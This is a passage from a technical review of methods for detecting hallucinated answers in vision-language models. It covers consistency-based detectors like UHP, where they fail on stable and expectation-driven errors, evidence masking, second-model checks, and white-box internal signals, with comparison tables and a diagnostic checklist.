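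Results for VLMs are similarly mixed. On LLaVA-Bench, which has only 60 questions, a simple word-overlap score beat every other score Shi and colleagues tried, including their own, for 4 of the 13 models. This supports UHP's approach of giving several measures to a trained classifier. A free-text version could combine the RadFlag share, the entropy and the distance between prototypes, if the developer has enough labelled answers to learn the weights.

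### Checking a caption claim by claim

A single score for a long caption has limited use because it doesn't show which part is wrong. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) split the caption into small claims, turn each into a yes/no question and put it to the same VLM. For claims that an object exists, they extract the nouns and insert them into a template to get questions such as "Is there a potted plant in the image?" For attributes and relations, GPT-4 extracts the claims and writes the questions.

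VLMs often contradicted their own earlier output. In one example, LLaVA-v1.5 described a room with a potted plant on the floor and a television on the wall, then answered "No" when asked about each. Han and colleagues suggest that patterns learned from text have more influence on a long description, whereas a short question directs the model to one visible fact.

They checked 100 of these short questions by hand for each of two VLMs. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the share of correct answers was:

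| Type of claim | "No" was correct | "Yes" was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Object exists | 94% | 97% |
| Relation | 77% | 74% |
| Attribute | 80% | 82% |

A "No" is therefore good evidence that the caption mentions an object that isn't in the image, but weaker evidence of a wrong attribute or relation. The percentages are based on an average of about 17 answers each, so a figure near 80% could be off by almost 20 points.

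The check could miss many invented objects despite the 97%. On AMBER's questions about absent objects, LLaVA-v1.5 correctly answers "No" 71.5% of the time. About 7.8% of the objects in its captions are invented, or 78 in every 1,000. If it rejected these at the same 71.5% rate, it would deny 56 and confirm 22. Those 22 would be only about 2% of its "Yes" answers, so "Yes" would be correct nearly 98% of the time even though more than a quarter of the invented objects passed the check.

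Han and colleagues use the check to train VLMs, not to warn users. For each image, they generate three captions and train the model to prefer those with fewer denied claims. After this training, the share of LLaVA-v1.5's AMBER captions containing a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, so the denials carry useful information. But its accuracy on AMBER's relation questions also fell, from 73.9% to 64.5%, apparently because it answered "no" too often.

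### Extending UHP to captions

Han and colleagues ask about each claim once. UHP could test each claim with altered images, paraphrases and negation, but this would require extracting the claims, negating each one correctly, and obtaining reliable labels.

Extracted claims have to preserve the caption's meaning. For example, "A man is holding a phone" is too strong a claim if the caption is "a man seems to be holding a phone". Each claim should also make sense alone, so "It is red" has to become "The bus is red". The number of True/False calls grows in proportion to the number of claims, so a caption with ten claims would take 280 calls at UHP's largest setting and 80 at its smallest. Checking claims cannot detect omissions from the caption.

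Captions also don't follow fixed templates like AMBER's, so a developer can't write their negations by rule. Each negation would need the same checks as UHP's generated statements, to make sure that it is not a contrary and that the object it describes exists.

Claims have one advantage over yes/no questions. Each claim is a statement from the caption, so the original answer is always "yes", and the agreement rates can't combine opposite biases. If a VLM accepted every statement, all its claims would have the same fourteen features, and its detector would score exactly 50%.

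Labeling the errors is probably the hardest part. Each VLM writes its own captions, so no benchmark can list the correct verdict for every claim in advance. AMBER's annotations cover the objects in its photographs and some of their properties, but a caption may also mention the weather or someone's mood. Many studies use a language model to judge the remaining claims. HEDGE used a single model to compare each answer with a reference and decide whether it was a hallucination.

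Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the judge mislabels 10% of all claims at random. It will label 260 claims wrong, 180 of them correctly, and 740 claims right, 20 of them incorrectly. A detector with a true AUC-ROC of 80% would appear to score 70%. If the judge and the monitored VLM tend to make the same mistakes, the measured score could instead be too high, because the judge would mark as correct the errors that the VLM confidently repeats. Gautam and colleagues recommend using several independent judges, either models or experts, and reporting how often they agree.

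## Where consistency-based detectors fail

Some wrong answers survive every change that a detector makes to the image or the wording. The replies for these stable errors look the same as the replies for a right answer. Suppose p is the probability that a VLM gives the wrong reply each time the detector repeats a particular question in altered form. With two possible replies, the expected pairwise agreement is:

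PA = p² + (1 − p)²

If a VLM answers a yes/no question wrongly with probability p, two independent replies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.905 when p = 0.95 and the VLM is nearly always wrong, and also when p = 0.05 and it is nearly always right. Question-aligned agreement (QA) has the same problem because it compares the replies with the original answer, not with the picture. If the VLM repeats its original answer 95% of the time, QA is about 0.95 whether that answer is right or wrong. Negation doesn't help either, because a VLM that mistakes a cushion for a cat judges "there is a cat" and "there is no cat" just as it would with a real cat.

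### A limit on recall

Here are invented figures for 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong:

| | All replies fit the original answer | Some replies differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Right | 640 | 160 | 800 |

The 80 stable errors have the same features as 640 correct answers, so any classifier based on these features must give all 720 the same score. It can reach 60% recall by catching the other 120 errors. To raise recall further, it has to flag all 720, which would reduce precision to 24% even if it made no other false alarms.

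The same overlap limits AUC-ROC. Suppose the classifier sorts the 280 inconsistent answers perfectly, ranking the 120 wrong ones above the 720 tied answers and the 160 right ones below them. Each tie between a wrong and a right answer counts as half a correctly ranked pair. The AUC-ROC is then 84%, and no better formula or larger training set would raise it.

These proportions are realistic for at least one model and benchmark. When Rosenfeld and colleagues required stability under both image changes and rewording, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate fell from 21% to 11%, compared with 20% to 11% in the table.

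Sampling more replies doesn't help a detector distinguish wrong answers from right ones that the VLM repeats equally often. If a VLM repeats a wrong answer 95% of the time and its replies are independent, all 8 replies at UHP's smallest setting give that answer in 66% of cases, and all 28 at its largest setting do in 24%. The larger setting leaves fewer errors that look perfectly stable, but it reduces the share of perfectly stable right answers equally if the VLM also repeats those 95% of the time.

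*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines such errors for text-only models. An error is "self-consistent" if 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. This is a weaker condition than giving the same answer after UHP's changes, because the input stays the same. Some wrong answers that meet it may still change when the image does.

A developer can measure the problem by using the labelled questions that UHP already needs to calculate the share of wrong answers whose replies all fit the original answer. This share is the recall that a detector can't reach without flagging every fully consistent answer. Ezzati and colleagues don't report it.

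### Errors that come from expectation

A VLM may answer from what it has learned about the world instead of from the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this with altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as a puma with five legs. All the VLMs answered questions like "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" correctly every time for the original pictures. For the altered ones, where the answer was always "no", their average accuracy was 25.11%, about half of what random guessing would achieve.

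*CounterCount* (2026) studies the same conflict with features such as ears and wheels, and traces it to associations that VLMs inherit from the language models inside them. Blurring the image slightly or replacing "sofa" with "couch" should not change such an association, so these errors are likely to persist across both kinds of change.

High error rates don't prove stability, but tests of uncertainty scores support it. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, used ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with one image that fits common knowledge and another that contradicts it. They also used MM-Vet, the general test on which VL-Uncertainty originally did well. The table gives AUC-ROC in per cent:

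| Model | VL-Uncertainty, MM-Vet | VL-Uncertainty, ViLP | Semantic entropy, MM-Vet | Semantic entropy, ViLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.3 | 55.6 | 81.3 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 85.9 | 58.6 | 86.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.7 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 52.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.7 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 64.2 |

Both scores are lower on ViLP for every model. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison within ViLP is cleaner. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the entropy of the model's token probabilities had an AUC-ROC of 83.2% on images that fit expectations and 48.4% on those that contradict them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUC-ROC fell from 68.4% to 44.5%. On the contradictory images, confidence was, if anything, slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Token entropy is a white-box score, but Park and colleagues report that semantic entropy, which compares sampled answers, also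 did much worse on these images with LLaVA.

Five-legged pumas are rare in ordinary photographs, so these experiments show a way that stable errors can arise but don't measure how often they do. PhD's counter-common-sense images test for the same failure, but a random sample of PhD's questions includes few of them. A developer who needs to know how a detector handles such errors has to add more of these images to the test set.

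Stable errors can have at least two causes. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a VLM fails because it doesn't perceive the evidence or because it doesn't use it well. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by testing whether the image can be reconstructed from the model's internal data and, independently, how far the model follows the image. If the internal data include the fifth leg, a white-box detector might find a trace of it, but if the model has lost that detail, the evidence has to come from another source.

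Some edits may change wrong answers that persist under blur. In the experiments with altered pictures, removing the background raised counting accuracy by about 21 percentage points and made the expected wrong answer much less common. The background apparently biases the model toward that answer. An edit that isolates the animal could therefore usefully be added to UHP's ten, but only for questions that don't concern the surroundings, and it requires a reliable tool for cutting out the background.

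### Right answers that change

The detector can also make the opposite error and flag a right answer because the replies disagree. In the invented example, 160 of the 280 inconsistent answers are right, so flagging all 280 produces 160 false alarms and catches 120 wrong answers.

Some false alarms are unavoidable with yes/no questions. If a VLM gives each answer a probability of 0.5, its replies are as inconsistent as they can be, but it still answers correctly half the time. Flagging such answers gives a precision of about 50%, however well the detector measures inconsistency. Open questions have many possible wrong answers, so a model that is guessing will usually be wrong, and the same inconsistency is stronger evidence of error.

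Even a fairly reliable VLM will usually contradict a correct answer at least once when tested on many altered inputs. If it replies correctly to 95% of altered inputs, independently each time, at least one of 28 replies will be wrong in 76% of cases. A rule that flags any disagreement would therefore flag about three-quarters of these correct answers. Requiring several contradictory replies avoids most of these false alarms, but it also misses more of the errors that the VLM repeats nearly every time.

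Other false alarms come from invalid edits, misread negations and, in free text, putting compatible answers in separate groups. Developers can reduce these by improving the inputs or the grouping, but a VLM that is undecided will produce false alarms even with perfect inputs.

### From one benchmark to another

Ezzati and colleagues also trained UHP's classifier on one benchmark and tested it on the other. The table gives AUC-ROC in per cent. The last column is the best of the twelve baselines, whose classifiers trained on the benchmark used for the test:

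| Tested on | Model | UHP trained on the same benchmark | UHP trained on the other | Loss | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | InstructBLIP-7B | 78.03 | 73.44 | 4.59 | 67.99 |
| AMBER | Qwen2.5-VL | 84.47 | 80.54 | 3.93 | 76.06 |
| AMBER | InternVL-4B | 81.29 | 77.73 | 3.56 | 70.45 |
| PhD | InstructBLIP-7B | 60.45 | 60.33 | 0.12 | 63.25 |
| PhD | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.12 | 67.83 | 11.29 | 74.49 |
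| PhD | InternVL-4B | 72.29 | 69.52 | 2.77 | 69.02 |

The AMBER results support the paper's conclusion that UHP has "robust transfer capabilities". A classifier trained on PhD loses about four points on AMBER but still beats every baseline by 4 to 7 points.

Transfer from AMBER to PhD is less convincing. For Qwen2.5-VL, UHP drops 11.29 points to 67.83%, too much to attribute to the choice of 400 test questions. This puts it below BERTScore, a black-box baseline that scores 70.67%, and below six of the seven white-box baselines, although some of the printed white-box values may be copying errors. The gap to BERTScore is within the margin of error, and UHP is still slightly ahead on AUC-PR (38.04% against 36.81%), but it no longer has the clear lead it had when trained on PhD.

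UHP was only about ten points above chance on InstructBLIP to begin with, so its loss of 0.12 points there is not evidence of good transfer. The InternVL-4B result is better evidence, though UHP beats the best baseline there by only half a point.

The comparison slightly favours the baselines, since their classifiers had labels from the target benchmark. This advantage is probably small for a classifier that uses a single score. Once it learns that a lower BERTScore means a higher risk, it ranks the answers in the same order whichever benchmark it was trained on, and AUC-ROC depends only on that order. By contrast, UHP's classifier has to learn how to weigh fourteen features against one another, and the best weights can differ between benchmarks.

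AUC-ROC also doesn't show whether a detector's threshold still works on new data. When Qwen2.5-VL's detector moves from PhD to AMBER, AUC-ROC falls by 4 points but accuracy falls by more than 9, from 85.89% to 76.50%. A rule that accepts every answer would probably be about as accurate. The detector still ranks answers almost as well, but the threshold learned on PhD no longer fits, so a developer who moves a detector to new questions needs some new labels to reset it.

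AMBER and PhD are also fairly similar, since both ask yes/no questions and mostly use ordinary photographs. Medical scans, screenshots or users' own questions would differ more. The results come only from open models, so it is unknown whether UHP's patterns or rate of stable errors would be similar in closed ones.

### InstructBLIP on PhD

UHP's weakest result was with InstructBLIP on PhD, even though it was trained and tested on the same benchmark. It scored below NLI and five white-box baselines: AvgProb, AvgEnt, MaxProb, MaxEnt and TokenSAR. They led by at most 2.8 points, but UHP had a 10-point advantage on AMBER that disappeared here. No detector in the comparison scored above 63.25%.

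In the ablations, UHP performed at chance level on these questions when it used only the replies to altered images. This would happen if most of InstructBLIP's errors came from something other than the picture, such as expectation, or if InstructBLIP changed its answers at random, whether they were right or wrong. The proportion of stable errors would distinguish the two explanations.

The misleading passages that precede some of PhD's questions may also contribute. The True/False prompt that Ezzati and colleagues show contains the image and the claim but has no place for such a passage. If they left the passage out, the VLM would answer the later prompts without the text that misled it, and disagreement with its original answer would be a useful sign of error. If they included it, the passage would mislead every reply in the same way and create stable errors. They don't report which they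 did, or how many of the 2,000 sampled questions had a passage. A detector for prompts with attached text should therefore be tested both with and without that text in the later prompts.

### Removing the evidence

Further agreement among a VLM's answers can't reveal a stable error, so a detector needs other information. One way to get it is to remove the part of the image that the answer should depend on, so that the right answer should be impossible to give. If the VLM still gives the same answer, it was probably not using that part of the image. UHP's edits, by contrast, are meant to keep the right answer the same.

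In *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty*, presented at an ICLR workshop, Avestimehr, Aye and colleagues (2025) removed the evidence relevant to each question and measured how much the VLM's output probabilities changed. They expected little change for unreliable answers. With four VLMs on A-OKVQA, the method was about as effective as existing probability-based scores, even when it used only the first token of the answer. The paper calls these methods black-box, but they all need token probabilities.

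Park and colleagues developed a similar method, VAUQ. It finds the image patches that receive the most attention from the model, masks them, and measures how much the entropy of the answer rises:

Rise = H(answer | masked image) − H(answer | full image)

A large rise suggests that the model relied on those patches. The final risk score is the entropy with the full image minus α times the rise, where α is a weight that the developer sets. The table compares the parts on ViLP, in AUC-ROC per cent:

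| Score | Image fits expectation, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image fits expectation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image contradicts it, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image contradicts it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 83.2 | 68.4 | 48.4 | 44.5 |
| Rise alone | 60.9 | 56.5 | 75.2 | 63.0 |
| Combined | 83.6 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 60.1 |

The rise detects many of the errors that entropy misses, which is the strongest evidence that removal can catch errors driven by expectation. It is much weaker than entropy on ordinary images, so it works as a supplement to entropy rather than a replacement.

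Checking whether an answer persists without the picture is a weaker test for hallucination when correct answers can persist too. A VLM that expects pumas to have four legs will correctly say "yes" when asked whether a normal puma has four legs, with or without the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens, the units in which a VLM receives a picture, only slightly lowered performance on a widely used hallucination benchmark. The test therefore shows whether an answer depended on the picture, but an answer that didn't may still be correct.

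In the invented example, suppose 60 of the 80 stable errors and 256 of the 640 consistent right answers persist after removal. Flagging all of these answers raises recall from 60% to 90%, but only 19% of the newly flagged answers are errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

VAUQ is fast because it doesn't generate more answers. On ViLP, it took 0.73 seconds per question with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty. But it needs attention patterns and token probabilities. A developer with API access could cover part of the image and repeat the question, which would take one or two more calls, but the reply would show only whether the answer changed, not by how much.

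Finding the right area to mask is harder without attention patterns, but a completely blank image may be good enough as a first attempt. On VisualCoT, where annotators marked the relevant area, VAUQ scored 77.8% for LLaVA with its own masks, 78.6% with the annotators' areas and 75.2% with a blank image.

A black-box version also has to treat "yes" and "no" answers differently when the question is whether something is present. If the VLM says there is a cat on the sofa and the detector then covers the sofa, the VLM should change its answer if it used the picture, so a persistent "yes" is suspicious. But a correct "no" should stay the same when the sofa is covered, so a persistent "no" means little.

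### Asking a second model

A different model is another source of new information. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this on text-only models in *Verify when Uncertain*. They first examined how much self-consistency scores could improve. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how strongly each answer entailed each of the others, and trained a neural network to predict errors from these measurements. The best existing scores performed nearly as well as the network, so a better formula for scoring the same answers would have added little.

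They then sampled ten answers from a second model and compared them with the first model's. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, average AUC-ROC rose by up to 7 to 10 points, depending on the dataset. A weaker second model could also help.

The added computation depends on the size of the second model. Checking a 7-billion-parameter model's answers with a 70-billion-parameter model adds ten times the original computation. Xue and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage method that accepts very consistent answers, rejects very inconsistent ones, and calls the second model only for those in between.

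Sending only inconsistent answers to a second model misses every stable error, because the method accepts consistent answers without a check. It doesn't save many calls either. To keep 95% of the improvement, the method still had to call the second model for 72% to 87% of questions. A developer who is worried about stable errors should send the consistent answers to the second model instead.

For a yes/no question, one reply from a second VLM may be enough, compared with the 10 to 30 calls that UHP needs. Its value depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the second VLM wrongly contradicts 20% of the 640 consistent right answers in the invented example, which makes 128 false alarms:

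| Share of the 80 stable errors that the second VLM contradicts | Errors caught | Precision of these flags | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (its errors are unrelated) | 64 | 33% | 92% |
| 25% (it shares most of them) | 20 | 14% | 70% |

In the second row, a flag means little because 11% of the consistent answers were also wrong. That row may be realistic for errors caused by expectation. On the altered pictures, VLMs gave the expected wrong answer about three-quarters of the time on average, so a second VLM would often agree with the first. Xue and colleagues' gains on text don't show how much a second VLM would help with images.

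A developer can measure the overlap by running both models on the labelled questions. If the second model is much more accurate, it may be simpler to use its answers directly, unless it is too slow or expensive to run on every question.

### Reading internal signals

White-box detectors could in principle find stable errors that can't be detected from the replies. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, say that methods based on outputs often miss confident hallucinations. Their detector trains a separate classifier on each of many internal signals and combines the best ones. Its best versions reached an AUC-ROC of 87.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one set of questions and 76.2% on another. But the paper compares it only with other internal methods and doesn't report results for confident errors separately. The detector also needs open weights and labelled answers.

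*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) examines more closely what such detectors respond to. The task is to judge whether each object that a VLM mentions in a caption is in the image. The study compares five white-box detectors with two labelled black-box in the paper, although those two use token probabilities and would count as white-box under the definition used for UHP.

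Invented objects tend to come late in a caption. The position of the word is therefore a detector in its own right, even though it uses neither the image nor the meaning of the caption. Averaged over six VLMs, it did nearly as well as the best white-box detectors:

| Detector | What it uses | Average AUC-ROC | Share of score change due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the word | 70.3 | Opposite effect |
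| Entropy | Spread of probability over words | 71.9 | No clear reliance |
| Internal Confidence | Image patches alone | 76.2 | None |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity between the word and image patches | 73.2 | 20% |
| GLSim | The same, plus similarity to the prompt | 79.5 | 67% |
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 81.3 | 93% |
| PAS | Attention to earlier words | 81.2 | 98% |
| Word position | Place in the caption | 79.7 | – |

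The last column comes from an experiment on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved the object towards the start, and recorded how far each detector's score fell. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed the meaning but kept the object in about the same place. The difference between the two results is the effect of position.

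SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance when the image was a blank grey rectangle, so they were hardly using the picture. When the prompt asked LLaVA to describe the smallest objects first, more hallucinations came early in the description and both detectors fell to near chance. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* gives another reason to be careful with attention, because in three VLMs the spatial pattern of attention had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct.

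In another experiment relevant to stable errors, Chen and colleagues kept the caption, replaced the image with a blank one, and checked whether the model still produced each hallucinated object. The white-box detectors beat the two probability scores by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUC-PR (on a scale from 0 to 1) on hallucinations that persisted, but the probability scores did about as well on those that depended on the image.

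White-box access therefore seems to help most with errors that come from language, where consistency checks are weakest. This advantage may be smaller on UHP's yes/no questions, because word position alone beat the probability scores on some of these errors, and a one-word "yes" gives a detector no position to use.

Weaker scores can still improve a combined detector. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a logistic regression on word position and all five white-box scores had an AUC-PR of 0.66, and adding the two probability scores raised it to 0.71. *HARMONY* (2025), which combines hidden states with token probabilities, reports gains of up to 4% in AUC-ROC over existing methods. These results don't involve repeated questions, but they suggest that a developer with white-box access should try adding UHP's features to a detector before discarding them.

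### Symptoms, causes and checks

Most of the checks below need only the labelled questions and the replies that a developer has already collected:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Recall stops rising until the detector flags nearly everything | Stable errors | Count the wrong answers whose replies all fit the original answer |
| The detector misses errors about unusual objects or scenes | The VLM answers from expectation | Test images that contradict common knowledge, and repeat the question with a blank image |
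| AUC-ROC is below 50% for one type of question | Wrong answers are more consistent than right ones | Compare agreement for right and wrong answers of that type |
| False alarms concentrate in one type of question | An edit changes the answer, or the "negation" is only a contrary | Measure accuracy on the edited images and read the statement pairs |
| Right answers often get True/True or False/False | Weak negation skill or a bias towards one reply | Compare how often this happens for right and wrong answers |
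| Answers change even when the input doesn't | Random sampling | Repeat the unedited question at the same temperature |
| Right free-text answers get high risk scores | The grouping separates compatible answers | Read a sample of the groups |
| AUC-ROC falls on new questions | The classifier learned patterns specific to the old ones | Compare it with a single untrained score on the new questions |
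| AUC-ROC holds but accuracy falls | The threshold no longer fits | Reset the threshold with new labelled answers |
| A second model rarely contradicts the errors | Both models make the same mistakes | Measure the overlap between their errors |
| A white-box detector works equally well with a blank image | It relies on word position or another shortcut | Compare it with word position alone |
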